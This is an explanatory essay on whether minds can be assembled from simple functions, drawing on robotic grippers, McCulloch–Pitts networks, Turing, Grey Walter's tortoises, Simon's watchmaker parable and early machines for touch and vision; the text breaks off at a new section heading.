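# Whether simple functions can be composed into higher cognitive capabilities: the argument and the evidence from speech, vision and touch

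## What it would mean to build a mind from simple functions

Since the 1940s, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have argued over whether a mind could be built from parts that have no mind of their own. Supporters point out that different machines can already do small pieces of what a person does, such as turning speech into text, picking out a face in a photograph, or adjusting the grip of a mechanical hand. They argue that enough such pieces, suitably joined, should yield the abilities people call mental, such as making a plan or following a conversation. Critics answer that some human skills may depend on a principle nobody has yet found, and that adding more pieces will not make up for its absence.

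In this argument, a *function* is a process that turns inputs into outputs, such as sound into letters or pressure on a fingertip into a change of grip. *Composition* joins functions so that the output of one becomes an input to another. Mathematicians write the simplest case as f(g(x)), where g works on x and f works on g's output. Functions may also run side by side, or form a loop in which an output returns a moment later as an input. A *higher cognitive capability* is an ability such as planning, understanding language or learning a new skill, and whether a system has one depends on what the system can do.

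"Simple" is harder to define. If there were no limit on what a part could do, the argument would be trivial, because the whole mind could count as a single function. A reasonable requirement is that no part already has the capability that combining the parts is supposed to explain.

### Holding an egg

Suppose that a gripper with two fingers has to lift an egg. A slip sensor outputs 1 while the egg slides and 0 while it stays put. A tightening rule adds a small step to the grip force each time it receives a 1. A limiting rule passes the new force on to the motor, unless it exceeds a ceiling, in which case the motor gets the ceiling. With F(t) for the force of each finger at moment t, s(t) for the sensor's output, d for the step and Fmax for the ceiling, the whole arrangement fits on one line:

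F(t+1) = min(Fmax, F(t) + d × s(t))

The force the gripper applies now affects whether the egg slides next, which completes the feedback loop. An object stays put as long as the load force, which pulls it along the fingers, is smaller than the grip force times the coefficient of friction, µ. *The role of skin mechanics in contact force variation under different friction* gives this condition for the human hand, and it also holds for a rubber finger. A 63-gram egg weighs about 0.62 newtons, so each of the two fingers carries 0.31. If µ is 0.4 and each finger starts at 0.25 newtons and tightens in steps of 0.1, up to a ceiling of 2, the egg slides until the sixth step, when each finger presses with 0.85 newtons. Each finger can then provide up to 0.34 newtons of friction, which is more than its load, so the sliding stops. The minimum grip force was 0.77 newtons, so the gripper has settled about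 10 percent above it. People keep a similar margin. *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* (Zangrandi, D'Alonzo and colleagues, 2021) reports that they grip with 10 to 40 percent more force than the minimum needed.

None of the three functions represents "holding" or "egg". The sensor reacts to sliding, the tightening rule adds to the grip force, and the limiting rule compares two numbers. If the shell is wet and µ drops to 0.1, the egg needs 3.1 newtons per finger, but the limiting rule stops the grip at 2, so the fingers drop the egg without crushing it. The egg can be held only if the force that prevents slipping is below the force that breaks the shell, and rearranging the three functions can't widen that gap.

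A real gripper comes close to this sketch. Shang, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *FORTE*, printed soft fingers with air channels inside and read the pressure in the channels 2,000 times a second. Their program detects slip from a sudden rise in vibration between 10 and 50 hertz, a band they chose to approximate that of certain touch receptors in human skin, and closes the gripper by a further 0.88 degrees each time. They also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its effect on performance. The gripper lifted 52.6 percent of objects over 310 trials with slip detection switched off, compared with 91.9 percent with it on.

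The benefit of slip detection depended on the object. On everyday groceries such as soup cans, the gripper succeeded in 1 of 80 trials without slip detection and 68 of 80 with it. On soft, fragile things such as raspberries and marshmallows, it succeeded in all 70 trials with or without slip detection, because the gentle starting force was already enough. Raw eggs fell in between, with 4 successes out of 10 without slip detection and 8 out of 10 with it. The gripper's program has no rule limiting its grip. Its rubber fingers limit it instead by bending before the shell breaks, which shows that the material can perform a function in a composed system, as code can. Even a crude controller that simply closed the fingers all the way held every raw egg, although it ruined the raspberries.

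The same approach extends to whole hands. Veiga, Edin and Peters (2020), in *Grip Stabilization through Independent Finger Tactile Feedback Control*, gave each finger of two robotic hands its own slip predictor and its own controller, with no channel by which one finger could inform another. Each controller keeps a running value y, which sets how fast the finger pushes inward:

y(t) = α × y(t−1) + (1 − α) × L

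Here L is 1 when the predictor predicts a slip within a tenth of a second and 0 otherwise, and α sets how slowly y fades. If α is 0.9, one predicted slip raises y from 0 to 0.1 and a second raises it to 0.19. If the predictor then predicts no slip, y falls to 0.171. The full controller also keeps y above a minimum computed separately for each finger. Hands with up to five such fingers held 39 different objects, though the predictors had trained on only four. When an experimenter pulled one finger away from a grasp of three or more, the others took up its share of the force, with any coordination between them happening through the object.

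These experiments had limits too. Round and irregular objects tended to rotate out of the grasp, a kind of slip the predictors could not detect. The experimenters also placed each object so that the thumb opposed the other fingers, so a person decided where the hand would grip. Veiga and his co-authors expect complex manipulation to require both independent fingers and some higher level of control above them.

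### Two claims that are easy to confuse

In LibreTexts' *Componentiality, Computability, and Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Michael Dawson illustrates the point about parts and wholes with a woven portrait of the loom inventor Joseph Marie Jacquard. The weave was so fine that guests of the computing pioneer Charles Babbage mistook the portrait for an engraving. A loom made it using 24,000 punched cards. Each card raised certain threads for one row, and no single card contained the picture. But whoever punched the cards was working from a picture, so the example doesn't show how to design the cards without one.

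The idea that a mind can be built from simple functions involves two claims. The *possibility claim* is that some composition of simple functions would have all the capabilities of a human mind. The stronger *construction claim* is that people can find such a composition by building parts and joining them with methods already known. The construction claim implies the possibility claim, but not the reverse, and most of the evidence bears on only one of them.

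Pure argument can support the possibility claim. For example, a 1943 proof showed that networks of very simple units can compute any finite logical function. The brain also supports the claim, if we grant that a single neuron does something simple. Dawson's LibreTexts chapter describes an assumption that classical cognitive science added, that whatever human thinking produces belongs to the computable functions, which some step-by-step procedure can work out. This assumption is substantive because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some functions are not computable. Dawson calls the underlying view a scientific hypothesis and lists what its supporters still have to supply, including the symbols, the basic operations and the way the mind controls them.

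To build a mind from simple functions, a builder would need to know which functions to use and how to connect them. With ten parts that each have two inputs, and any input able to come from any of the ten outputs, there are 10 to the power of 20 possible wirings. Even with a proof that one of them works, the builder would still have to find it. With very small parts, such as single logic gates, it is easy to believe that some composition would suffice but very hard to find it. Larger parts, such as a working speech recogniser, shorten the search, but it is less obvious that the available parts include everything the whole requires.

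Evidence from building machines bears mainly on the construction claim. A gripper that holds eggs is evidence that known methods can handle that task, but it has almost no bearing on whether every human ability is computable. Similarly, a long run of failed projects would count against the construction claim without affecting the possibility claim.

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* relies on this distinction. The paper defends computation as a way to theorize about cognition, but criticizes the field of AI for sliding from theoretical possibility to practical feasibility. It offers what it presents as a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning roughly that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. If the proof applies to what engineers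 do, it seriously weakens the construction claim without affecting the possibility claim. That is a big assumption, because a proof of this kind depends on its formal model of the task, and a problem that is intractable in general can have easy special cases.

### What a missing principle would be

In *The relationship between matter and life* (2001), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks asked why artificial models of living things never worked as well as the originals. He considered four explanations: a few wrong settings, too little complexity, too little computing power, or something fundamental that nobody had imagined. He reasoned that if any of the first three is right, the necessary ideas already exist and progress should be fast once somebody finds the fault. If the fourth is right, builders need a new idea, and more of the same will not be enough.

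Brooks illustrates this with a simulation of falling and colliding objects whose programmers have left out mass. The falls look right, since a ping-pong ball and a billiard ball drop together without air, but the collisions come out wrong. The example can be taken further than Brooks took it. A faster computer would let the programmers divide time more finely, which would make the falls more exact but leave the collisions as wrong as before. Adding objects would only produce more wrong collisions. A *missing principle* is an undiscovered idea that plays the role of mass here. Without it, more parts, data or computing power would not produce a given skill.

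Such an idea need not be mysterious. In the interview *The Deep Question*, Brooks denied that he meant anything outside biology or chemistry. He compared the idea to computation. Scientists who had never encountered computation would probably be unable to explain a working computer, yet a good mathematician of the late nineteenth century could have learned the concept in days.

Each kind of shortage should lead to a different pattern of improvement when it is fixed, and the egg gripper illustrates several of them. If sensors are missing, adding them should sharply improve performance only on tasks that need the missing information, as happened with the soup cans once slip detection was on. If data are short, errors should shrink as examples accumulate, mainly in the conditions the new examples cover. Shang and colleagues found that their force estimates were badly wrong above 8 newtons, a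 range that only three of their trials had reached, and more trials there would be the obvious remedy. If computing power is short, an old method should improve when it runs faster. Brooks's example was chess, where a 1965 program examined a few thousand moves a second and Deep Blue examined 200 million when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, although the essential ideas were already in place. If engineering effort is short, known faults should disappear one at a time without any deep new insight. One such fault was the gripper's slow motors, which once caused it to drop a can of crisps even though it had detected every slip.

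If a principle is missing, all of these additions should help with neighbouring tasks while one class of failure persists. This is hard to establish, because a plateau can have several causes. The same gripper failed with a peeled hard-boiled egg in all ten trials, and more attempts would have produced more failures. The egg was so slippery that it slid smoothly, without the catch and release that the detector relies on. To address this, Shang and colleagues propose textured fingers and additional kinds of sensor. When adding one resource does not help, that is evidence that the resource was not the bottleneck. It becomes evidence for a missing principle only if adding the others does not help either.

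Learning complicates this, because a machine may acquire a concept that nobody programmed into it. If the programmers of the faulty simulation let it adjust a number for each object until its collisions matched recorded ones, that number might come to function as mass. The programmers might still be unable to state the principle, but it would not count as missing under the definition above, because data and computing power were enough to produce the skill.

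### Capability and experience

Axios covered the Texas gripper under the headline *UT researchers develop sensitive robot hands* (Axios, 2026). The word "sensitive" is accurate in the sense that the device responds to small forces, but no experiment with the gripper supports the claim that the hand feels the raspberry.

Success at a task is almost by definition evidence of capability, but whether it is also evidence of conscious experience is disputed. Some philosophers hold that a mental state is nothing more than what it does, so a system with every human capability would also have experience. Others hold that a system could do everything a person does and feel nothing. Tests of skill cannot settle the dispute, because a perfect score is compatible with both views. Even people do some skilled things with little awareness. Zangrandi and colleagues describe the regulation of grip force as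 largely unconscious, and report that small local slips make the hand tighten in about half the minimum time that a voluntary response requires. A person may feel the glass she is holding but be mostly unaware of the adjustments that keep it in her hand.

This is also part of why speech, vision and touch became the test cases. Each begins with a raw physical signal (pressure waves in air, light on a surface, the deformation of skin) and ends with a result a person can use, such as recognizing a word, noticing an obstacle or tightening a grip, so an engineer can build a candidate system and count its mistakes. But the engineer cannot learn the method from experts, because they do not know it. Hardly anyone can explain how they hear the difference between "bat" and "pat", though nearly everyone can do it. Such skills are therefore a sensible place to look for any missing principle.

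## The first arguments for assembling a mind from parts, 1943–1962

The earliest arguments for composition concerned parts much smaller than an ear or a hand. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts, began with the single nerve cell. Because a nerve cell either fires or stays silent, much as a statement is either true or false, McCulloch and Pitts proposed treating a network of cells as a network of statements joined by "and", "or" and "not".

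### Networks built to order

At each time step, their idealised cell, now known as a threshold unit, counts its active excitatory inputs, which push it towards firing. If the count reaches a fixed threshold, the unit outputs 1 at the next step, and otherwise it outputs 0. Any active inhibitory input stops the unit from firing. Later versions usually replace this veto with a negative weight, which lowers the total instead. McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of either kind can do the same things, apart from differences in timing.

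A single unit with two excitatory inputs computes "x and y" if its threshold is 2, and "x or y" if its threshold is 1. But no single unit can compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Suppose a unit gave x the weight a and y the weight b, and fired when the total reached a threshold θ. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so θ is above 0. It must fire for x alone and for y alone, so a and b are each at least θ. When both inputs are 1, the total is then at least 2θ, which is above θ, so the unit fires when it should not.

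Three units are enough to compute the exclusive or of two binary inputs, x and y. Unit A fires when x − y is at least 1, unit B fires when y − x is at least 1, and unit C fires when the sum of the outputs of A and B is at least 1.

| x | y | A | B | C (exclusive-or) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same method works for any such table, however many inputs it has. For each row that should give a 1, the builder adds a unit that fires only for that row. The inputs that are 1 in the row excite the unit, any input that is 0 in the row stops the unit from firing if it turns on, and the threshold equals the number of 1s. A final unit fires if any of these row units fires. The exception is the row in which every input is 0, because no input excites its unit. McCulloch and Pitts therefore excluded functions that give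 a 1 when every input is 0, but adding one input that is always on removes this restriction.

This is why such units can compute any finite logical function, but the recipe can be extremely wasteful. Suppose a network has to report whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are on. Half of the 1,048,576 rows should give a 1, so the recipe needs 524,288 row units and one more to collect their outputs. If the inputs hold steady while the network works, 19 copies of the exclusive-or network can do the same job with only 57 units, by combining the inputs in pairs as in a knockout tournament. The proof guarantees that the huge network exists but doesn't show how to find the small one, which depends on noticing that oddness can be worked out two inputs at a time.

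McCulloch and Pitts tried their method on an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment leaves a feeling of heat, while one that stays longer feels only cold. In their formula, the "cold" cell fires after the cold receptor has been active for two moments in a row. The "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor was active one moment ago, or if the cold receptor was active three moments ago and silent two moments ago. But the cold receptor also falls silent when a long contact ends, so the network wrongly signals heat then too. Requiring that the cold receptor was also silent four moments ago would fix this. Their method turns any such formula into a network, but a person has to find a formula that fits the facts. In 1943 nobody could have written one for following a conversation.

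They still claimed that specifying the brain's network would contribute everything psychology could achieve, because no unit of mental life could be smaller than the activity of one neuron. They were more careful about learning. They showed that a network with fixed connections and loops could reproduce the effect of connections that change, but denied that this was a factual explanation of how brains learn. They also pointed out that indefinitely many networks satisfy the same formula, so behaviour alone cannot reveal the wiring. This makes it harder to find out how the brain works, but an engineer needs only one network that does the job.

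### Turing's inference

Alan Turing argued from organs rather than cells in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He thought one strong reason for believing that thinking machines were possible was that engineers could already imitate any small part of a man. Microphones imitated the ear, television cameras imitated the eye, and remote-controlled robots could balance on their limbs using servo-mechanisms, motors that correct their own errors. He saw little point in copying nerves closely, because he thought the circuits of electronic computers already had the essential properties of nerves, since they could carry information from place to place and store it.

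Turing then considered replacing every part of a man with machinery. The machine would have cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and some sort of electronic brain. He thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical. With the technology of 1948, the machine would be immense, even if its brain stayed in one place and controlled the body from a distance. It would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which would endanger the public, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport.

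Turing therefore proposed to work on a brain with almost no body, largely leaving out the organs he had used as evidence that a thinking machine was possible. He planned to try it on games, languages, translation, code-breaking and mathematics. He considered learning a language the most human of these activities, but feared that it depended too much on senses and movement to be feasible.

The report also described networks of simple two-input units connected at random, which Turing proposed to organise by training, much as a teacher shapes a child. With training, a builder does not have to know the right connections in advance, but does need a method that finds them in a reasonable time.

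Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing built the separation of brain from body into a test. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw typing as an advantage because it draws a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, so a machine could pass without being able to handle objects.

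The same paper contains a more general argument that the material of a machine does not matter. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that jumps between distinct states, provided someone gives it that machine's table of states. Turing's example was a wheel with three positions and a lever that can stop it, which needs a table of only six entries. The computer then running at Manchester had about 10 to the power of 50,000 states, too many for anyone to write out the table entry by entry. Nobody had such a table for a person. Like the 1943 proof, the argument begins with a complete description of the behaviour the machine is supposed to produce.

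Later in the paper Turing compared the mind to an onion. Whenever someone explains a mental operation mechanically, a critic can say that the operation was only a skin and that the real mind lies underneath. Turing asked whether peeling away the skins would ever reveal a real mind, or whether the last skin would have nothing inside it, in which case the whole mind would be mechanical. He did not claim that this was a convincing argument, and it isn't one, because removing some layers doesn't show that there is no core. But it does show that critics who dismiss every ability as superficial once it has been explained make their claim about a hidden core impossible to test.

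### Walter's tortoises

While Turing set the body aside, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter was building one in his house in Bristol. He knew he could not copy a brain of ten billion cells, and wondered whether its abilities came less from the number of cells than from the richness of their connections. According to *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003), Walter calculated that 1,000 elements could be connected in about 10 to the power of 300,000 ways. A simple count gives the same figure, since 1,000 elements have a million possible one-way links, including links from an element to itself, and each link is either present or absent. Walter took the number as a sign of how much variety a small system could produce, but it also means that a builder might have to search through a vast number of wrong wirings.

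Walter began with two elements, A and B, and listed seven modes for them. Both can be inactive, A or B can be active alone, or both can be active independently. A can also drive B, B can drive A, or each can drive the other, in which case the two behaviours alternate. By December 1949 he was demonstrating two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to his book (Walter, 1953), lists the functional parts of each as "two receptors, two nerve cells, two effectors".

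The receptors were a photocell and a switch that closed when something pushed or tilted the shell. The nerve cells were two radio valves, each operating a relay. One motor drove the front wheel, and the other turned the wheel and the photocell together, so the photocell always faced the way the wheel pointed. The light level and the shell switch determined what the motors did.

| Condition | Driving motor | Steering motor | Result |
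|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Half speed | Full speed | Wanders in loops while scanning for light |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Heads roughly towards the light |
| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Shell pushed or tilted | Alternates between half and full | Alternates between full and half | Pushes and turns until clear |

The last row shows how much a single connection can change. Normally the two valves amplify the signal from the photocell. When the shell touches something, the switch connects the output of the second valve back to the input of the first, and the amplifier becomes an oscillator that flips the relays about once a second. While the valves oscillate they cannot amplify, so the tortoise stops responding to light until it is past the obstacle. No component ranks avoiding obstacles above reaching the lamp, though an observer would say the tortoise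 does. In notes from around 1960, which Holland published in full, Walter wrote that a tortoise on its way to a light would also butt small objects aside and sometimes seemed to arrange them neatly against the wall.

This was good evidence that a few simple functions can together produce behaviour that none of them produces alone, and roboticists returned to the idea in the 1980s. Walter went further and wanted his models to show some measure of thirteen attributes, including curiosity, free will "in the sense of unpredictability", foresight and the association of ideas. Holland points out that six of the thirteen belonged to a separate learning circuit. The behaviour Walter called free will came from the rotation of the photocell. A tortoise placed at an equal distance from two equal lights did not get stuck between them, because its photocell pointed at one before the other.

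Walter's boldest claim concerned self-recognition. Each tortoise carried a lamp that lit only while its steering motor was running. In front of a mirror, the photocell detected the lamp's reflection, which stopped the steering and turned off the lamp. With the light gone, the steering restarted, the lamp came back on, and the cycle repeated. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, a web page on the history of the tortoises, reproduces Walter's description of the machine "jigging like a clumsy Narcissus". He argued that an observer might accept the same behavior in an animal as evidence of some degree of self-awareness.

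The circuit gives little support to that reading. It responds to any light that disappears when the photocell points at it, whatever the source. A white surface would work in place of a mirror, and two tortoises facing each other fell into a similar oscillation. The tortoise did nothing afterwards that it could not have done before. It detected only a flickering lamp and gained no information about itself, unlike an animal that uses a mirror to find a mark on its own body.

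The surviving evidence for the dance itself is also weak. Walter recorded the tortoises' paths by fixing candles to their backs and taking long-exposure photographs. Holland notes that in the mirror photograph the candle is far brighter than the lamp, and that the path looks as if the tortoise repeatedly approached the candle's reflection and bumped into the glass each time. The web page also reports second-hand that people who built replicas in Bristol could not satisfactorily reproduce the behaviour Walter described.

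The automatic recharging worked less well in practice than in theory. As the battery ran down, the amplifier weakened, which was supposed to stop the bright lamp in the hutch from repelling the tortoise. The tortoise would then drive in, recharge, and leave once the light repelled it again. Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked, and Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, left alone, would run out of power before reaching the hutch. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch never had a charger.

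Newspapers claimed more for the tortoises than Walter did. New Zealand Press Association's *American Brain Expert's Ingenious Toy Tortoise Has Human Fallibilities* said the machine had microphones and could recognise colour, and *This Toy Tortoise Begs and Sulks* said it sulked for days when it received misleading instructions. Boden writes in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that such publicity was one reason scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys for nearly thirty years. Scientists should have taken more seriously the behaviour that the photographs do support, such as finding a light and getting round an obstacle.

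### Simon's watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) offered a general account of how a large system could be put together in a reasonable time, which neither Walter nor Turing had. Herbert Simon was a professor of administration who had helped write early problem-solving programs. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch as one long assembly, which falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

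Suppose that the chance of an interruption at each step is p, and that E(k) is the average number of steps needed to get k parts together. Adding one more part takes one more step, and with probability p the watchmaker has to start again from nothing. So E(k+1) = E(k) + 1 + p × E(k+1), and for an assembly of n parts this works out as:

E(n) = (1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1) / p

With p at 1 percent, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small groups, 10 larger ones and the watch itself) at an average of 10.57 steps each, or about 1,170 steps in all, which makes him roughly 2,000 times faster.

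Simon's own estimate was about 4,000. He reasoned that Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies, but that Tempus loses 20 times as much work at each interruption (100 parts against 5) and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. Most of the difference comes from the figure of 5 parts, which is about right for Hora's failed attempts. But nine out of ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and each of those uses 10 parts.

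The size of the advantage depends heavily on the interruption rate. If p is one in a thousand, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. When Simon applied the parable to evolution, he warned against taking his number seriously. He concluded that complex things arise much more quickly when there are stable intermediate forms.

Unlike Hora, who already had a design for his watch, someone building a mind has to find one. Simon's second example, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, is closer to this problem. The safe has 10²⁰ possible combinations, exactly as many as there are ways to wire a machine with ten two-input parts. Blind search would take fifty billion billion trials on average, but if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Simon thought people solve problems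 the same way, by trial and error guided by signs of partial progress.

Whether anyone can build a mind part by part therefore depends on whether the builder can tell that each part, such as a speech recogniser, works before the rest of the machine exists. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when its parts affect one another only weakly. He compared it to a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in each room reach the same temperature within hours, but temperature differences between rooms last for days, so each room can be studied separately for an afternoon. He also argued that evolution favours systems with stable sub-assemblies, because other systems would take too long to appear. If he was right, brains probably have such parts too, although they need not be the ones an engineer would choose.

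Walter's tortoise shows that a working machine need not have a separate part for each function. It uses the same two valves to find the light, avoid the glare and get past obstacles. Nobody could have built the obstacle-avoider separately and added it later, because it is the light-seeker with one extra connection. Simon wrote that inferring the behaviour of a complex whole from its parts is hard, so "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". Such a person accepts that simple parts can make up a mind but doubts that we can construct one by assembling them.

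### From parts to the whole

Written out in full, Turing's inference of 1948 runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines can imitate the ear, the eye and the limbs.
2. So machines can imitate any small part of a person.
3. A person consists of small parts.
4. So a machine can imitate a whole person.

Turing offered this as a reason for belief, not a proof, and it has some weight because each imitated organ removes one possible obstacle. But even if the first three statements are true, the last does not follow without a way to join the parts. In the exclusive-or network, for example, if a builder feeds x and y into unit C first, and then lets C's output excite unit A while y inhibits it, A computes "x and not y", so the network gives the wrong result although every unit works correctly. Errors can also accumulate when the wiring is right. If 100 functions run in sequence and each is correct 99 percent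 of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is free of errors only 37 percent of the time, unless later stages can correct earlier ones.

Replacing a man part by part seems to avoid the problem, since his own body supplies the connections. If no replacement changes what he can do, he can still do all of it after the last one. But this requires much more of each part. A microphone imitates the ear in that both turn sound into an electrical signal. To take the ear's place, it would have to send the auditory nerve the signals that the brain is set up to receive. Turing's examples showed that machines could do roughly the same job as an organ, which is not enough for the replacement argument.

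The step from the first statement to the second is weaker still, because it assumes that the parts already imitated are typical of the rest. Threshold units show how this assumption can fail. Suppose that engineers had only excitatory units and had never thought of inhibition. They could build "and", "or", majority votes and countless other functions, but no number of units would give them exclusive-or, which has to switch off when the second input comes on. Without inhibition, turning on another input can never lower any unit's total, so it can never switch the output off. The engineers could not tell from their successes that they were missing a principle, and might reasonably expect to build exclusive-or next.

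Turing's examples neither show nor rule out that human abilities depend on a missing principle of this kind. They came from the places where the body meets the physical world, and engineers knew exactly what signal to capture there. A microphone turns the sound of "bat" into a varying voltage, but it does not distinguish "bat" from "pat". A list of parts that goes straight from the microphone to an electronic brain leaves out whatever makes that distinction.

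## Early machines for speech, sight and touch, 1961–1976

In the 1960s engineers began to build the stages between a sense organ and a decision, which Turing's list of organs had left out. One of the earliest attempts concerned touch. Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student of the information theorist Claude Shannon at MIT, fitted motors and sensors to a mechanical arm of the kind used to handle radioactive material, and connected it to a computer with a memory of about 8,000 words. He finished his thesis on it in December 1961.

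### A hand that felt for its blocks

Ernst's paper *MH-1, A Computer-Operated Mechanical Hand* (1962) lists the hand's sensors. Contacts on the fingers closed when they touched something, rubber pads measured where and how firmly the hand was gripping, and a switch under the wrist closed when the hand rested on the table. Photodiodes on the fingers reacted to the shadows of dark objects, but the hand had no camera. Nils Nilsson's *"Hand-Eye" Research* (2009) quotes Ernst's explanation that "organs for vision are too difficult to build at the present time".

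A program of nine instructions made the hand sweep the table until it bumped into a box, measure the box and record its position. The hand then groped for a block, measured and grasped it, felt its way back to the box, dropped the block in and searched for another. Each instruction called a routine, such as one for grasping a small object to the right of the hand. The routine specified which sensors should be touching something, and a lower level of the program selected the motors needed to produce that contact.

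The computer also kept checking the sensors whose readings were supposed to stay the same. If a reading changed, the computer looked through nearby steps of its program for a point where that change was intended, and carried on from there. So if the hand ran into a block on its way to begin a search, it skipped the search, even though nobody had written an instruction for that case.

The same rule could go wrong, because a touch might match a step unrelated to the situation, and the program could not return to what it had been doing. Ernst reported about one senseless action, such as shoving the box away, for every five successful operations. That is a success rate of about 83 percent, so if the mistakes were independent, the hand would put away five blocks in a row without a mistake only about 40 percent of the time. Another program stacked the blocks into a tower that sooner or later collapsed,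 but Ernst did not report its height.

Ernst argued that computers made stupid mistakes because they lacked information, not because of any essential shortcoming. One of his own examples supports this. When the hand touched the box while searching for blocks, it grasped the box and tried to put the box inside itself. After a programmer added a line saying that the target was a small object, the hand recognised the box, noted its new position and resumed the search. Other faults required larger changes. The program had no measure of progress, so it could try half a dozen times to grab a block without detecting a problem. It also attributed every unexpected change to the hand's own movements, so Ernst expected it to have trouble with objects that moved by themselves.

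### From edges to objects

In July 1966 the mathematician Seymour Papert gave MIT's summer workers a plan to build "a significant part of a visual system" (*The Summer Vision Project*, Papert 1966). The project has since become a byword for overconfidence because it is remembered as an attempt to solve vision in one summer, which was more than the plan proposed. Papert chose the task partly because people could work on its pieces independently. One program would find regions of constant colour or texture, others would trace and describe their boundaries, and a last one would match the descriptions against known objects. By the end of July the system was supposed to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, and in August, cigarette packs, tools and cups.

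The memo is a plan and contains no results. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970), Papert and his colleague Marvin Minsky told the US Defense Department's research agency that current systems worked well only on very simple objects with few shadows or reflections. They also said they still barely understood textures, which the 1966 plan had included among its starting measurements.

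Papert's plan began with surfaces. According to the 1970 proposal, earlier programs for recognising geometric objects had usually worked from edges, in five stages:

1. A camera records the brightness at each point of the picture.
2. A program calculates how sharply the brightness changes from point to point, which makes contours stand out.
3. A program finds edges and other features and describes them in symbols.
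4. A program groups the features into objects.
5. A program identifies each object from its description.

The fourth stage is the least obvious, because a line drawing doesn't show which surfaces belong together. *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972) explains how Adolfo Guzman's program SEE works this out from the corners. Where three lines meet in a fork, SEE links all three surrounding regions, since a fork is usually the corner of a single solid. Where three lines form an arrowhead, it links the two regions on either side of the shaft. A T-shaped junction usually means one object partly hides another, so SEE can use it to cancel a link.

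A drawing of a cube with three visible faces has one fork in the middle and three arrowheads around it. The fork links each pair of faces once, and each arrowhead links a different pair, so every pair has two links. SEE separates strongly connected groups that are joined by only one link, so it can delete a single link that a chance alignment adds between the cube and the block behind it. None of these rules is specific to cubes. The fork rule fails at corners that point inwards, and SEE often failed on walls of closely packed blocks.

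Researchers at MIT also combined touch and sight. An early report reprinted in MIT Technology Review's *the tricky challenge of making machines that see* describes a computer, television camera and mechanical arm that located blocks on a table and stacked them without step-by-step instructions. The arm could build the tallest possible tower or sort the blocks by size into separate stacks.

Terry Winograd's blocks-world program, SHRDLU, took typed English commands and moved simulated blocks. It had no camera or real arm. To put one block on another, it called separate procedures to clear the top of the first, find space on the second, grasp the block and move the hand. Each procedure could call others, so clearing a block might mean finding somewhere to put a pyramid that was on top of it. The program kept a record of which goal had led to which, so it could answer questions about why it had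 moved something.

SHRDLU could plan, in the sense relevant here, by combining procedures that each did something much simpler. But it read the positions of its blocks from its own memory, so it avoided the errors a camera would have introduced. Minsky and Papert also warned that the demonstration would not work as well if the operator changed the subject.

### Errors across five stages

In 1970 the MIT laboratory was running a line-finding program, SEE and a learning program in sequence. Minsky and Papert reported that small errors by SEE, caused by faults in the lines it received, still did too much damage at the highest level. Errors accumulate here as they did in the chain of 100 functions. If each of five stages is right 95 percent of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is:

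0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774

The chain makes a mistake on almost a quarter of its pictures. Whether the stages fail independently matters less than one might expect. The chain gets 75 percent of pictures right if no two stages ever fail on the same picture, and 95 percent if all five fail on exactly the same ones.

Minsky and Papert wrote that improving each stage had never given satisfactory results under real conditions, and proposed letting later stages send work back to earlier ones. A. K. Griffith's edge-finder already did this on a small scale. Its first pass often missed real lines but seldom reported false ones. A second program then checked whether the lines formed reasonable shapes and listed places where a line might be missing. The system rechecked those places with better tests that would have been too slow to run on the whole picture.

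Suppose that each stage in the five-stage chain detects 80 percent of the errors made by the stage before it, and that a second attempt, using a different method, is right 95 percent of the time. A stage whose output is checked then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988. The last stage has no successor to check it, so it stays at 0.95. The whole chain is now right with probability 0.988⁴ × 0.95, or about 91 percent, and each of the first four stages repeats its work on only 4 percent of pictures. The gain depends on using a different method for the second attempt, because the first method would probably make the same mistake again on the same data.

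Feedback also makes the parts harder to build separately. Griffith's first pass was useful because it made the kind of mistakes that the next program could catch, which nobody could have learned by testing the line-finder alone.

### The charge of combinatorial explosion

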